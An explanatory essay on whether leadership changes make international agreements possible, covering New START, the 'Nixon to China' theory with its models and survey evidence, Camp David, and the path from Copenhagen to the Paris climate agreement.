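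New START was due to expire in February 2021 unless both sides agreed to extend it, which they could do once, for up to five years. Obama's officials briefly considered an extension in 2016 but did not raise it with Russia. Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China and covered all Russian nuclear weapons, and in late 2020 his officials failed to negotiate even a short extension. Joe Biden announced the day after his inauguration that he would seek the full five years. The two governments completed the extension on 3 February, two days before the deadline.

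Biden's extension of New START is stronger evidence of a new leader's effect than the treaty's signing was. Putin had been offering an extension since 2019, neither side's forces had changed much, and Trump had not accepted the offer. Biden also needed no Senate vote, because the treaty already included the option to extend.

The benefit lasted about two years. Both sides had paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and after invading Ukraine in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western efforts to defeat Russia in Ukraine as well as British and French nuclear weapons. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) called the suspension legally invalid, though Russia said it would keep to the limits. Washington stopped sharing its data and later offered talks on a successor treaty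 without preconditions. Russia declined in December 2023, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Neither country had changed leaders since the extension, so the war explains the breakdown much better than a change of leadership does.

New START could not be extended again in 2026, but the United States and Russia could have kept to its limits informally. Putin proposed this in September 2025 for one year. Trump called it a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. When the treaty ended on 5 February 2026, Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" one. His officials complained that New START had left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. There had been pressure to drop the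 limits under Biden too. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that his administration appeared to be preparing options for a larger deployed force in 2024. A few days after the treaty expired, Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START and What It Means* argues that the treaty's expiry need not lead to an arms race and might make room for a new kind of arms control. That would probably have to involve China, which has little reason to accept limits. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. In a statement released before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, President Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that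 the other two countries make deep cuts first. But Trump told Fox News that day that the Chinese had asked him to give up 2,000 weapons in return for stopping their build-up, which he called "a hard thing".

The summit's promise of a dialogue on nuclear risks did not change Moscow's position much. Kommersant reported in *Рябков* (2026) that the next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, saw no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well. He said further meetings of the three presidents might bring a detailed discussion closer.

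## Does it take a hawk to make peace?

Richard Nixon arrived in Beijing on 21 February 1972 and met Mao Zedong the same day. The United States had refused to recognise Mao's Communist government since 1949 and still dealt with the rival government on Taiwan. Nixon had made his name in the late 1940s by pursuing suspected communists. In December 1971 Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, remarked that only a Republican, perhaps only a Nixon, could have made this break and got away with it. Political scientists have since turned the remark into a theory that hawks find it easier than doves to make peace because nobody suspects them of wanting peace too much.

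If the theory is right, a new leader's reputation can matter as much as what the leader wants, and an agreement may be most likely after an election that seemed to rule one out.

### The road to Beijing

Within two weeks of taking office in 1969, Nixon told Henry Kissinger to explore better relations with China, a month before Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border. China's leader, Mao, had not changed, but the danger from the Soviet Union gave him a strong reason to respond. The opening therefore does well on the test of whether policy changed soon after the leader did, at least on the American side.

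But the opposition that only Nixon could supposedly overcome had already weakened. Coyer (2013), in *Congress, China and the Cold War*, argues that the United States and China could not have established working relations without earlier changes in American politics, above all in Congress. House and Senate hearings in 1965 and 1966 reshaped the debate on China. At the Senate hearings, scholars argued for containing China without isolating it. By the time Nixon took office, the China lobby, which campaigned for Taiwan, had lost much of its influence. Public opinion also shifted, and by the spring of 1971 polls showed that more Americans favoured than opposed giving Beijing a seat at the United Nations. Democratic politicians were competing for invitations to visit China.

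Nixon never established full diplomatic relations with Beijing. Jimmy Carter, a Democrat with a much more dovish reputation, did so on 1 January 1979. Coyer describes how Carter's administration went around Congress. Congress responded that spring with the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to supplying Taiwan with defensive weapons. So a dove could recognise Communist China, but only after a hawk had visited, and he met resistance in Congress.

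### Why a hawk's word counts for more

The usual explanation of the hawk's advantage is that voters lack a president's intelligence reports and expert advisers, so they judge a deal partly by who recommends it. Cukierman and Tommasi (1995) worked this out formally in *When Does it Take a Nixon to Go to China?*

Some made-up numbers show how the reasoning goes. Suppose the public thinks there is a 40% chance that a deal with a rival would be safe. A hawk in office would propose the deal with probability 0.9 if it were safe and 0.1 if it were not. A dove would certainly propose it if it were safe, and would propose it with probability 0.8 even if it were not. Once a proposal arrives, the chance that the deal is safe is the share of all proposals that come from safe situations:

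Hawk: (0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.86

Dove: (0.4 × 1.0) ÷ (0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.40 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.45

A proposal more than doubles public confidence that a deal is safe when a hawk makes it, but barely changes that confidence when a dove makes the same proposal. If voters approve any deal they think is more likely safe than not, a hawk can persuade them even if they initially put the chance that it is safe at just over 10%, while a dove needs them to start above 44%.

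However, hawks are credible because they often say no. A more extreme hawk might propose the deal with probability 0.3 if it is safe and 0.01 if it is not. Voters would be 95% sure that such a leader's deal was safe, but the leader would propose only three in ten safe deals. The theory therefore favours moderate hawks, who are tough enough to be believed but not so tough that they rarely make an offer.

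Cukierman and Tommasi also show when the effect should appear. In one of their models, a leader can propose a policy to the left or right of the present one, and voters accept or reject it. Applied to foreign policy, the model assumes that conditions call for a softer line with probability *p*, for a harder line with the same probability, and otherwise for no change. A dove prefers a softer line and proposes one unless conditions call for a harder one. Voters who see the dove's proposal therefore believe it is justified with probability *p*/(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.2, that is only 25%, and they vote no, even when the dove is right. Once *p* exceeds one third, they are willing to trust the dove too. So hawks have an advantage in large policy changes that are rarely justified, such as recognising an enemy, and a much smaller one in routine diplomacy.

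The theory extends beyond foreign policy. Cukierman and Tommasi point to Carlos Menem, who brought market reforms to Argentina despite his Peronist party's tradition of state intervention. They also give a counterexample, Margaret Thatcher, who privatised British industry as her supporters expected.

Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish disagreements about information from disagreements about values. Better information can settle an argument about whether a rival will cheat, but not one about whether it is wrong to deal with communists at all. Politicians know which kind of disagreement an issue involves and voters don't, so a right-wing president who adopts a left-wing policy can signal that the evidence supports it.

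These accounts mostly leave out the rival. Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, models two states that don't know each other's preferences and have two periods to learn whether they can cooperate. An early offer is risky because the other side may exploit it. Schultz also notes that reaching out to a rival moves a hawkish party towards the political centre, where it may win votes. A dove who makes the same offer gives opponents a chance to call the government soft.

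If hawks regularly made peace, voters would stop thinking of them as hawks, and their advantage would disappear. The theory also needs to explain how doves sometimes reach agreements, as Willy Brandt did in 1970.

### What a dove has to pay

Kreps and colleagues argue that a dove can get a treaty approved but has to make more concessions than a hawk would. Doves have difficulty convincing the public or legislature that a deal is safe, which the paper calls the *credibility gap*. The concessions a dovish president makes to close this gap, usually extra defence spending, are the *ratification premium*. They write that Hubert Humphrey could have gone to China if he had beaten Nixon in 1968, but "his ticket would have been more expensive".

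In their model, a politician's satisfaction with a given level of military spending is

(1 − *m*) + *γ* × *m*/(*m* + *f*)

where *m* is the share of national resources that the country spends on its military, *f* is the rival's share, and *γ* is how hawkish the politician is. The first part is what remains for civilian use. The second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing over, which grows with its share of their combined military effort.

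Suppose the country spends 15% and its rival 10%. A treaty would require each to cut five percentage points, but the rival might cheat and keep spending 10%.

| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (*γ* = 0.4) | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| Hawk (*γ* = 0.9) | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.35 |

The dove is better off with the treaty even if the rival cheats, because the dove wanted to spend less anyway, while the hawk gains only if the rival complies. So a senator who doesn't know whether the rival will cheat can find out from a hawk's signature but not from a dove's.

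A dovish president can get around this problem by winning over a senator who knows the subject and is hawkish enough that others will follow. Kreps and colleagues argue that this senator's support is informative even when everyone knows the president won it with concessions. A well-informed hawk would demand much more to endorse an unsafe treaty than a safe one, so other senators can judge the treaty by the size of the concession. The concession usually has to be military, because a senator who called a treaty safe in exchange for a new road would convince nobody.

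Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties, each with one Republican and one Democratic president.

| Agreement | President | Main price of support | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Nixon | A new submarine and bomber, which he largely wanted anyway | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | A rise in defence spending of about 4%, after he had asked for 3% | None |
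| SORT (the Moscow Treaty), 2002 | George W. Bush | Almost nothing | 95–0 |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | About $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear arsenal | 71–26 |

In 1972 Nixon's defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked at the last minute for the Trident submarine, the B-1 bomber and other spending. Kissinger later wrote that the administration was "determined to do" these things anyway. Nixon then sent aides to talk to hawkish senators and conservative opinion-makers. Henry Jackson, the most influential hawk, accepted a promise of equal limits in the next treaty.

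### How close Carter came

Carter had promised in his inaugural address to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons, and in 1977 he cancelled the B-1. He inherited a nearly complete SALT II from Nixon and Gerald Ford but set it aside to try for deeper cuts. The treaty that he and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979 limited each country to 2,400 long-range launchers and bombers, falling later to 2,250. The equal limits met Jackson's demand for equality, but he still compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

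The administration needed another hawk. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, had helped Carter pass the Panama Canal treaties, but he wanted to run for president and came out against SALT II on 27 June. That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat and defence specialist. Carter's aides expected other senators to follow his lead. Senators found the subject difficult (Lawton Chiles told a reporter that it "hurts your head"), so they looked for a colleague they could trust.

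Nunn offered to support the treaty if Carter raised defence spending, after inflation, by at least 4 to 5% a year. Carter objected in public because this was more than even the Pentagon had asked for, and senators on the left warned him against funding new weapons to win support for the treaty. In December he announced an increase of about 4%. By then the discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba had delayed the Senate hearings, and Iranian militants had taken American diplomats hostage. The Foreign Relations Committee had approved the treaty by only 9 votes to 6. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan then ended the treaty's chances, and Carter asked the Senate to put off the vote.

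Kreps and colleagues cite Dan Caldwell, who wrote a history of the debate and thought the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in the second half of August. If so, Carter failed mainly because of events abroad and lost time. But the Senate never voted, and Nunn was still asking for more in mid-December. The two countries broadly kept to the limits anyway, and Ronald Reagan, a critic of the treaty, observed them until 1986.

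Ford's experience weakens the theory's link between party and credibility. He was a Republican with an almost finished treaty, yet Reagan attacked him from the right over détente during the 1976 primaries, and Ford put the negotiations aside. Being in the hawkish party didn't protect him from more hawkish rivals within it.

### Trust or party loyalty?

The second pair of treaties, SORT and New START, makes a cleaner comparison because their limits were similar. Bush's negotiators finished SORT in about five months. It allowed each side 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads. Senator John Kerry called it as flimsy a treaty as the Senate had ever considered, but an amendment to strengthen its verification failed by 50 votes to 45. New START had a much harder time in the Senate. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy in Obama's White House, told Kreps that Bush could have argued "trust us", but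 that senators did not trust Obama to have made the best deal.

Some of the difference came from circumstances. By 2010 Russia had invaded Georgia, and the Senate was more polarised than it had been in 2003. The Republicans had also just done well in an election and had reason to deny Obama a success.

The voting record also fits a simpler explanation, that doves support arms treaties whoever signs them, while many hawks support them only when their own side does. Kreps and colleagues list 15 arms control agreements since 1945. The nine signed by Republican presidents each won at least 87 Senate votes, including those of at least 96% of voting Democrats. Of the six signed by Democratic presidents, one passed unanimously, three passed with between 71 and 83 votes, and two never passed. Only 7% of voting Republicans supported the test ban treaty in 1999, and 32% supported New START. A hawkish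 president may therefore win easily without convincing anybody, because the doves vote yes and the hawks are reluctant to fight their own leader. In 1972 Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, made that calculation when he said Republican right-wingers had "nowhere else to go".

Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that partisanship and hawkishness look the same in their model and are hard to tell apart in practice. Either would make treaties costlier for a dove, so their main conclusion doesn't depend on which one is responsible. Greater polarisation makes the premium larger and gives Democratic presidents more reason to use executive agreements instead. It can also leave the president with the more ambitious treaty with a larger military effort overall, because the extra spending outweighs the cuts.

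The premium suggests that the choice of leader often has more effect on the terms of an agreement than on whether there is one. But the premium can become more than a president is willing or able to give, as it did for Carter.

### What voters tell researchers

Surveys can separate trust from party loyalty better than Senate votes can. In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story, so any systematic difference in their answers comes from the difference between the versions. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, used fictional US presidents to compare reactions to hawks and doves who sought better relations with a foreign enemy. Hawks had a clear advantage. Respondents were more confident in the policy when a hawk pursued it, as the information theory predicts, and they came to see the hawk as a moderate, as Schultz suggested.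 Hawks kept their advantage whether the overture succeeded or failed.

The same two researchers then asked how people react when the hawk or dove leads a rival country. They ran two experiments with American adults in 2021 and published them in 2022. Respondents read about a tense rivalry with Russia in the Arctic in 2027. Half read that the Russian president was known for favouring military solutions, and half that he was known for favouring diplomatic ones. In the scenario, he then announced that he was closing Russian bases, and respondents said whether the United States should build more bases in the region, keep the same number or close some.

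In the first scenario, with 2,186 respondents, the United States had nine bases and Russia had seven. In the second, with 2,389 respondents, Russia had nine and the United States had seven. In each, the researchers also varied how many bases Russia closed.

| Stronger side in the Arctic | Russian offer | Average support for closing US bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
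| United States | Close 1 of 7 bases | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | Close 5 of 7 bases | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | Close 1 of 9 bases | 18% | Under 3 points |
| Russia | Close 7 of 9 bases | 44% | 6 points |

Foreign doves did better than foreign hawks in three of the four conditions. In the exception, Russia closed one base but still had more than the United States, and the small difference between dove and hawk could have been due to chance. Respondents in that scenario were 31 points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace than that the hawk did. But the military balance mattered more to them than the leader's sincerity, so this belief did little to make them want to close American bases.

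A larger offer did not significantly narrow the gap between hawks and doves, though the researchers had expected it to. They also found no sign that respondents favoured doves because they thought doves would be easier to exploit.

A hawk's reputation therefore seems to help at home but hurt abroad. The evidence is stronger for ordinary Americans than for governments. Respondents who most resembled political elites, for example in education and income, answered much like everyone else, but a real president would know far more about a Russian leader than survey respondents could learn from a few sentences.

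Foreign governments may also favour doves regardless of their sincerity. *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* (Clare, 2014) argues that a dove with a hawkish opposition has more bargaining power, because the other side makes concessions to keep the dove in office and avoid a likely replacement who would be harder to deal with. On this argument, the threat of a change of leader can bring about an agreement even if the leader stays.

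### Hawks in democracies, doves in dictatorships

Goldfien combines the two sets of findings by arguing that a hawk's advantage with voters should matter only where voters can remove the leader. In a democracy, the leader must persuade the public, so a hawk has a better chance of making peace. An autocrat has less need to persuade anyone, so success depends on whether the autocrat wants peace, and doves want it more. Foreign governments therefore prefer to negotiate with a democratic hawk, who can deliver on a deal, or an autocratic dove, who will pursue one eagerly. Mao, for example, told Nixon in 1972 that he "preferred rightists".

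Goldfien tests the theory on two cases chosen because they differ in almost everything except the pairing of leaders. One case is Reagan and Gorbachev. Nixon visited Gorbachev in July 1986 and urged him to deal with Reagan rather than wait for a more dovish successor. Gorbachev later wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people". Goldfien found no sign that Reagan worried about whether Soviet public opinion would let Gorbachev keep his promises.

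The other case is Israel and Egypt. Before Menachem Begin became Israel's prime minister in 1977, he had led an armed underground movement and spent ten years opposing the trade of land for peace. Anwar Sadat, who had ruled Egypt since 1970, complained to the US ambassador in 1975 that Israel had no leader who could guide its public. In September 1977 he sent an envoy to a secret meeting in Morocco with the Israeli foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, and in November he flew to Jerusalem and addressed the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Police broke up student protests in Egypt, and foreign ministers resigned over Sadat's policy, but he continued it.

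Begin and Sadat reached the Camp David accords in September 1978, with Carter as mediator, and signed a peace treaty in March 1979. Israel gave back the whole Sinai peninsula, which it had captured in 1967. Before the Knesset voted on the accords, 75% of Israelis supported them. Many thought that if Begin, of all people, accepted such concessions, there was no alternative. But the vote, 84 to 19 with 17 abstentions, also fits the simpler explanation from the US Senate, since most of the Labour opposition voted for the accords while some of Begin's own party did not. Had Labour made the same deal, Begin would probably have led the campaign against it.

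Scholars also disagree about whether Sadat was a hawk. Cukierman and Tommasi count him among the hawks who made peace, because he had launched the 1973 war against Israel. Goldfien calls him a dove, based on what he said before and soon after he took power, including an early proposal to reopen the Suez Canal through an agreement with Israel. Judging leaders by their early views is a sensible safeguard, since otherwise anyone who made peace would look like a dove. Even so, a theory about hawks and doves is hard to test when careful scholars can classify the same leader as either.

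Both of Goldfien's cases succeeded, and both paired a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove. They can show that the mechanism operated, but not how often such pairs fail or other pairs succeed. Goldfien recognises this and suggests a study of all international rivalries. Brandt's treaties would count against the theory, since he was a dove in a democracy, though he nearly lost office over them. So might the opening to China, because Mao was hardly a dove. Goldfien presents the theory as probabilistic, so single exceptions don't refute it.

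He also argues it explains why Israel made peace with King Hussein of Jordan in the 1990s but not with Hafez al-Assad of Syria, whom he considers a hawk. The comparison is useful because Yitzhak Rabin governed Israel during the main negotiations with both. But Syria wanted back the Golan Heights, a strategic plateau Israel captured in 1967, while peace with Jordan required Israel to give up far less.

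The theory's weakest claim is that autocratic doves are free to make peace. Goldfien accepts that some autocrats answer to powerful colleagues but argues that a hawk has no special advantage with them, because they already know the facts. In Moscow, however, rivals who knew the facts still used alleged softness on Germany against both Beria and Malenkov. Even Gorbachev kept his generals out of the Oka decision. Sadat had less to fear from his colleagues, but in October 1981 Islamist soldiers whose grievances included the peace with Israel killed him at a military parade. His successor, Hosni Mubarak, kept the treaty.

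## Why did the Paris Agreement succeed in 2015 when Copenhagen had failed in 2009?

Barack Obama went to Copenhagen in December 2009 and to Paris six years later to help conclude a worldwide climate agreement. Both times, his negotiators wanted much the same deal, in which each country would set its own target for greenhouse gas emissions, without being legally bound to meet it, and other countries would review the results. The Paris conference adopted such a deal after the Copenhagen conference had refused to. The United States had the same president both times, so the explanation must lie in what Obama did differently or in what had changed elsewhere.

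### The shadow of Kyoto

In 1992 the US Senate approved the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty with broad goals and few specific obligations, with almost no opposition. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then set binding limits on emissions, but only for developed countries. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel opposing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or bind the United States without also committing developing countries.

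Bill Clinton's government helped shape the Kyoto Protocol and signed it, accepting an emissions target of 7% below 1990 levels. But Clinton never asked the Senate to ratify it, and George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. Milkoreit's 2019 study of the American role, *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, argues that this damaged US credibility with other governments for more than a decade.

### The last day in Copenhagen

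When Obama took office, countries had already agreed to finish a successor to Kyoto by December 2009, which left Todd Stern, his climate envoy until 2016, ten months to prepare. Denmark, the host, realized that developing countries would refuse binding targets and that the United States would not accept them without developing countries, so it drafted a political agreement as a first step. In Georgetown University's *Todd Stern* (2019), a podcast interview, Stern recalled that someone leaked the draft on the second or third day of the conference. Developing countries that had not known about it were furious, and for more than a week the Danes could not get a representative group into one room.

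Stern said that by the last night the talks looked likely to produce "literally nothing". About 30 leaders worked until about three in the morning. The next afternoon Obama heard that the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, was meeting the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa, and he walked in unannounced. Within about an hour China had agreed to register its commitments with the UN instead of simply announcing them, and to allow some international review of its reports. It had resisted both all year.

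The Copenhagen Accord followed from this deal, but the full conference worked by consensus and did not adopt it. *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord* (Bodansky 2010) describes how a few countries led by Sudan, Venezuela, Bolivia and Nicaragua called the small-group drafting a "coup d'état" against the United Nations. After an all-night session, the conference agreed only to "take note of" the accord.

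Some participants blamed poor chairing for the failure at Copenhagen. Bodansky argued in the Belfer Center's *The International Climate Change Regime*, a policy brief from the same period, that the problems in the UN talks were more fundamental. He also thought the Copenhagen Accord might be the high point of climate diplomacy for some time, since mid-level officials were unlikely to achieve what national leaders could not. But governments formally adopted most of the accord's content in Cancún a year later, and in Durban in 2011 they agreed to negotiate a new agreement covering all countries by 2015.

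According to Milkoreit, other countries rejected the Copenhagen Accord in 2009 because they found it unfair, doubted it would work and resented the secrecy. The first two objections also apply to the Paris Agreement, which lets rich countries choose their own targets too. Countries that accepted it must have become more confident that others would act, or given up hope of a stronger agreement.

### A promise that depended on the Senate

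In 2009 Obama offered to cut American emissions by about 17% from their 2005 level by 2020, but the offer depended on a bill that was still before Congress. The bill would have introduced cap and trade, in which the law limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits within that limit. The House of Representatives passed it in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212.

In the Senate, John Kerry worked for months with a Republican, Lindsey Graham, and an independent, Joe Lieberman, on a version of the climate bill that also supported nuclear power and offshore drilling. According to The Week's *How Washington politics killed the climate bill*, the deal fell apart just as they were about to present it. In July 2010 the Democratic leader gave up on finding the 60 votes needed to end debate.

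Many environmentalists blamed the climate bill's failure on Obama's decision to put health care first. Skocpol (2013) is not persuaded. In *Naming the Problem*, she points to the 60-vote rule, Democrats from coal and oil states, and above all the Republican Party's move to the right. John McCain had repeatedly sponsored bills to limit carbon, but he withdrew his support, and in the end no Republican senator backed any version. If she is right, a more determined president would probably have failed too.

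Skocpol also wrote in January 2013 that the White House was unlikely to make global warming a top issue that year or the next. She was right that Congress would do nothing, but Obama could act without it.

### The second term

On 25 June 2013, five months into his second term, Obama announced a Climate Action Plan that did not depend on Congress. As EESI, an environmental policy institute in Washington, explains, the Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate them without a new law.

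Power plants produced nearly 40% of the country's carbon pollution. In the White House memorandum *Power Sector Carbon Pollution Standards*, Obama told the EPA to propose limits for existing plants by June 2014 and finish them a year later. The agency nearly kept to this schedule, and in August 2015 Obama announced the final rules, the Clean Power Plan. He called it the most important step the country had ever taken against climate change (White House, 2015).

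The policy had precedents in Obama's first term. The EPA had set emissions standards for cars, and it had proposed limits on new power plants in April 2012, seven months before the election. But most of the emissions came from existing plants, and Obama moved to regulate those only after he had won, when he no longer had to worry about losing votes in coal-producing states. Neither he nor his opponent, Mitt Romney, had made climate change an issue in the general election campaign, so voters had given him no particular mandate to act on it.

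Obama also brought in John Podesta, Clinton's former chief of staff, to push the plan through the government departments. Podesta had been Stern's boss and mentor, so the negotiators now had a powerful ally in the White House.

Milkoreit argues that by 2015 Obama could credibly claim to be cutting emissions without help from Congress. Part of that credibility came from luck, because new drilling methods had made natural gas cheap and power companies were replacing coal with it. Milkoreit calls this a major reason why American emissions fell in the three years before Paris. She says the case for trusting the United States rested on "a very shaky foundation", since the next president could reverse most of Obama's climate policies.

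### The announcement with Xi

Kerry became secretary of state in February 2013 and went to Beijing that April. In June, Obama met China's new president, Xi Jinping, at Sunnylands, California, where they agreed to work together on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in air conditioners. RealClearWire's *Stern's Climate Lesson for the Trump Administration* (2024), a review of Stern's memoir, covers both the trip and the meeting.

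In January 2014 Kerry asked Stern what they should do next. Someone on Stern's team suggested that the United States and China announce their targets for Paris together. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China would want to be seen "walking down the aisle" with the United States, because it had long negotiated as part of the developing world. He and Kerry proposed it to the Chinese in February, and the two governments negotiated for nine months without a leak. Each could pull out if it found the other's target too weak.

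Obama and Xi announced their countries' climate targets in Beijing on 12 November 2014, eight days after the Republicans won control of the Senate. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the United States intended to cut its emissions by 26–28% from the 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and non-fossil sources to supply about 20% of its energy by then.

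Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, complained that China would not have to do anything for 16 years. That was unfair, because by American estimates China would need 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of new low-carbon power to keep its pledge, close to the total generating capacity of the United States. But China had promised only that its emissions would stop growing, and had set no limit on how high they could rise first.

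The announcement also offered a way around the old division between developed and developing countries. The 1992 convention gave countries "common but differentiated responsibilities", which developing countries took to mean that rich countries had to act first. Obama and Xi kept the phrase but added "in light of different national circumstances", which suggested that a country's duties could change as it grew richer. The Paris Agreement uses the same words. In September 2015 the two presidents issued a second statement, published by the White House as *The United States and China Issue Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015). It presented a common vision for Paris and included a sentence on reporting that went into the agreement almost unchanged.

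Milkoreit uses the idea of a *k-group* to explain why the United States and China cooperated on climate while competing on almost everything else. A k-group is the smallest set of countries that can produce enough of a shared benefit to make the effort worthwhile for them. In 2015 China produced 25% of the world's emissions, the United States 13%, the European Union 10% and India 7%. Together they made up 55%, the same percentage of developed countries' emissions that the Kyoto Protocol had needed to take effect. Each had more reason to act if the others did. Neither the United States nor the EU could form such a group without China, and once Washington and Beijing had agreed, other countries could hardly insist on a design that both opposed.

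### What had changed elsewhere

China, unlike the United States, had a new leader. Xi took over the Communist Party from Hu Jintao in November 2012 and became president the following March. He agreed to his first climate deal with Obama less than three months later, so the case looks at first like another example of a new leader making an agreement possible.

But the reasons for the change were older and broader than Xi. Smog in Beijing reached record levels in January 2013, and much of it came from burning coal, so some of the same policies could reduce both smog and carbon emissions. China-US Focus' *The Path to Paris* (2021) traces the cooperation to changed domestic priorities in both countries. Hu's government had already promised in 2009 to cut emissions per unit of economic output by 40–45% by 2020, and the chief climate negotiator, Xie Zhenhua, served under both Hu and Xi. The obvious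 alternative to Xi in 2012 was Li Keqiang, who became premier and declared "war" on pollution in March 2014. Li would probably have taken a similar line, though perhaps with less authority to commit China so publicly.

Clean energy had also become much cheaper. Solar panels cost about 80% less at the end of 2015 than they had six years earlier. In *The future of the Paris climate regime*, a speech at Yale, Stern (2018) endorsed the view of a White House colleague, Brian Deese, that falling costs gave countries the confidence to agree to an ambitious deal. Lower costs would have made a target easier for any leader to accept.

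France, the host in 2015, had learned from Denmark's mistakes. The World Economic Forum's *How the world got a climate deal* (2015) describes preparation as the French answer to Copenhagen. French leaders visited more than 140 countries, according to E&E News' *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis and reached a new climate accord*. They invited heads of government to the opening instead of the end, so that leaders gave their negotiators a political push and then went home. This must have helped, since secrecy was one of the three complaints in 2009. But Milkoreit points out that a chair has to stay neutral between proposals. Good chairing can therefore explain why the conference reached an agreement, but not why it chose this design.

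Two critics of strong climate policy lost power shortly before the Paris conference. Malcolm Turnbull replaced Tony Abbott as Australia's prime minister in September 2015, and Justin Trudeau beat Stephen Harper in Canada's October election. The new leaders improved the mood, and Canada supported a tougher temperature goal in Paris. But both leaders came with the emissions pledges that their predecessors had submitted.

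### An agreement designed around the Senate

The Paris Agreement kept the main ideas of the Copenhagen Accord and developed them.

| | Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Paris Agreement, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions targets | Set by each country, not legally binding | The same, with a new target every five years |
| Temperature goal | No more than 2°C of warming | Well below 2°C, with efforts to stay within 1.5°C |
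| Reporting | Separate rules for developed and developing countries | Binding rules for all, with flexibility for countries that need it |
| Drafting | About 25 leaders and ministers at the end of the conference | All countries, over four years |
| Status | A political document that the conference "took note of" | A treaty under international law, adopted by consensus |

Each country's target is its *nationally determined contribution*. A country must submit one, report its emissions and progress, and go through an expert review, but it breaks no rule by missing the target. Nearly all the targets were ready before the final talks. Kelly Sims Gallagher, who was on the US negotiating team, told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that this made those talks easier than earlier ones.

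This design let Obama join by executive agreement, without a Senate vote. A president can do this only if existing authority covers what the country promises. The agreement's reporting requirements repeated or extended ones that the Senate had approved in 1992. A binding emissions target would have been a new obligation, requiring a two-thirds vote.

Less than three weeks before the conference opened, Kerry said that the deal would not include binding emissions cuts. Fortune (2015) reported that French President François Hollande replied that without a binding agreement there would be no agreement, and that his foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, suggested Kerry was "confused". The final text gave each side part of what it wanted, with binding procedures and non-binding targets. According to Milkoreit, the Senate's hostility helped the American negotiators because it made it easier to believe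 that they could accept nothing more.

The arrangement almost failed on the last day over one word. The final draft said developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead with emissions cuts across their whole economies, where earlier drafts had said "should". In UN texts "shall" creates a legal duty, so the United States would have been legally bound to adopt such a target, while developing countries would not. Kerry recalled thinking, "We cannot do this and we will not do this," according to The Week's *How a single word could've derailed the entire climate change pact*.

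Nobody has shown how "shall" got into the text. A British official told Climate Home News it was a typing error, and a senior American called it a "technical error", but some developing countries wanted to keep it. Kerry spoke to the Chinese, Indians and Brazilians. Stern, still baffled by the mistake, said in The Hill's *Negotiator* that it set off 90 minutes of argument. Shortly after seven in the evening on 12 December, a clerk read out a list of typographical corrections that included the change to "should", and at 7:26 Fabius declared the agreement adopted. "Shall" still appears 143 times in the text, by the World Economic Forum's count, because the United States did not object to purely procedural duties.

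Some scholars, including the political scientist Robert Keohane and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer, doubted that voluntary targets would achieve much. Stern replied that many countries would have refused binding targets, and that the rest would have set lower ones for fear of missing them. His side was betting that countries would do more over time out of concern for their reputations. He conceded that the first targets fell well short of the agreement's goals.

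### Did it depend on Obama?

Obama's presence was not enough to make Copenhagen succeed. Stern's memoir, *Landing the Paris Climate Agreement* (2024), treats the whole period as a single seven-year negotiation. He has an obvious interest in showing that persistence paid off, but the record mostly supports him. The agreement's design dates from 2009 and the 2015 deadline from 2011, both before Obama's re-election. His second term added the power-plant rules and the announcement with Xi.

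The best way to judge how much these mattered is to imagine that Romney had won in 2012, which would have taken only a modest change in the vote. Skocpol notes that Romney had once been open to cap and trade but turned against it, and that while seeking the Republican nomination he began to question whether human activity was warming the planet. He would hardly have regulated existing coal plants or spent nine months negotiating a joint climate target with Beijing. The Paris conference would still have taken place, and cheaper solar power and Chinese smog would still have encouraged countries to act. Without American involvement, though, China would probably have promised less. Europe would have had no reason to give up binding targets to suit the Senate, and might have led another agreement without either of the two largest emitters.

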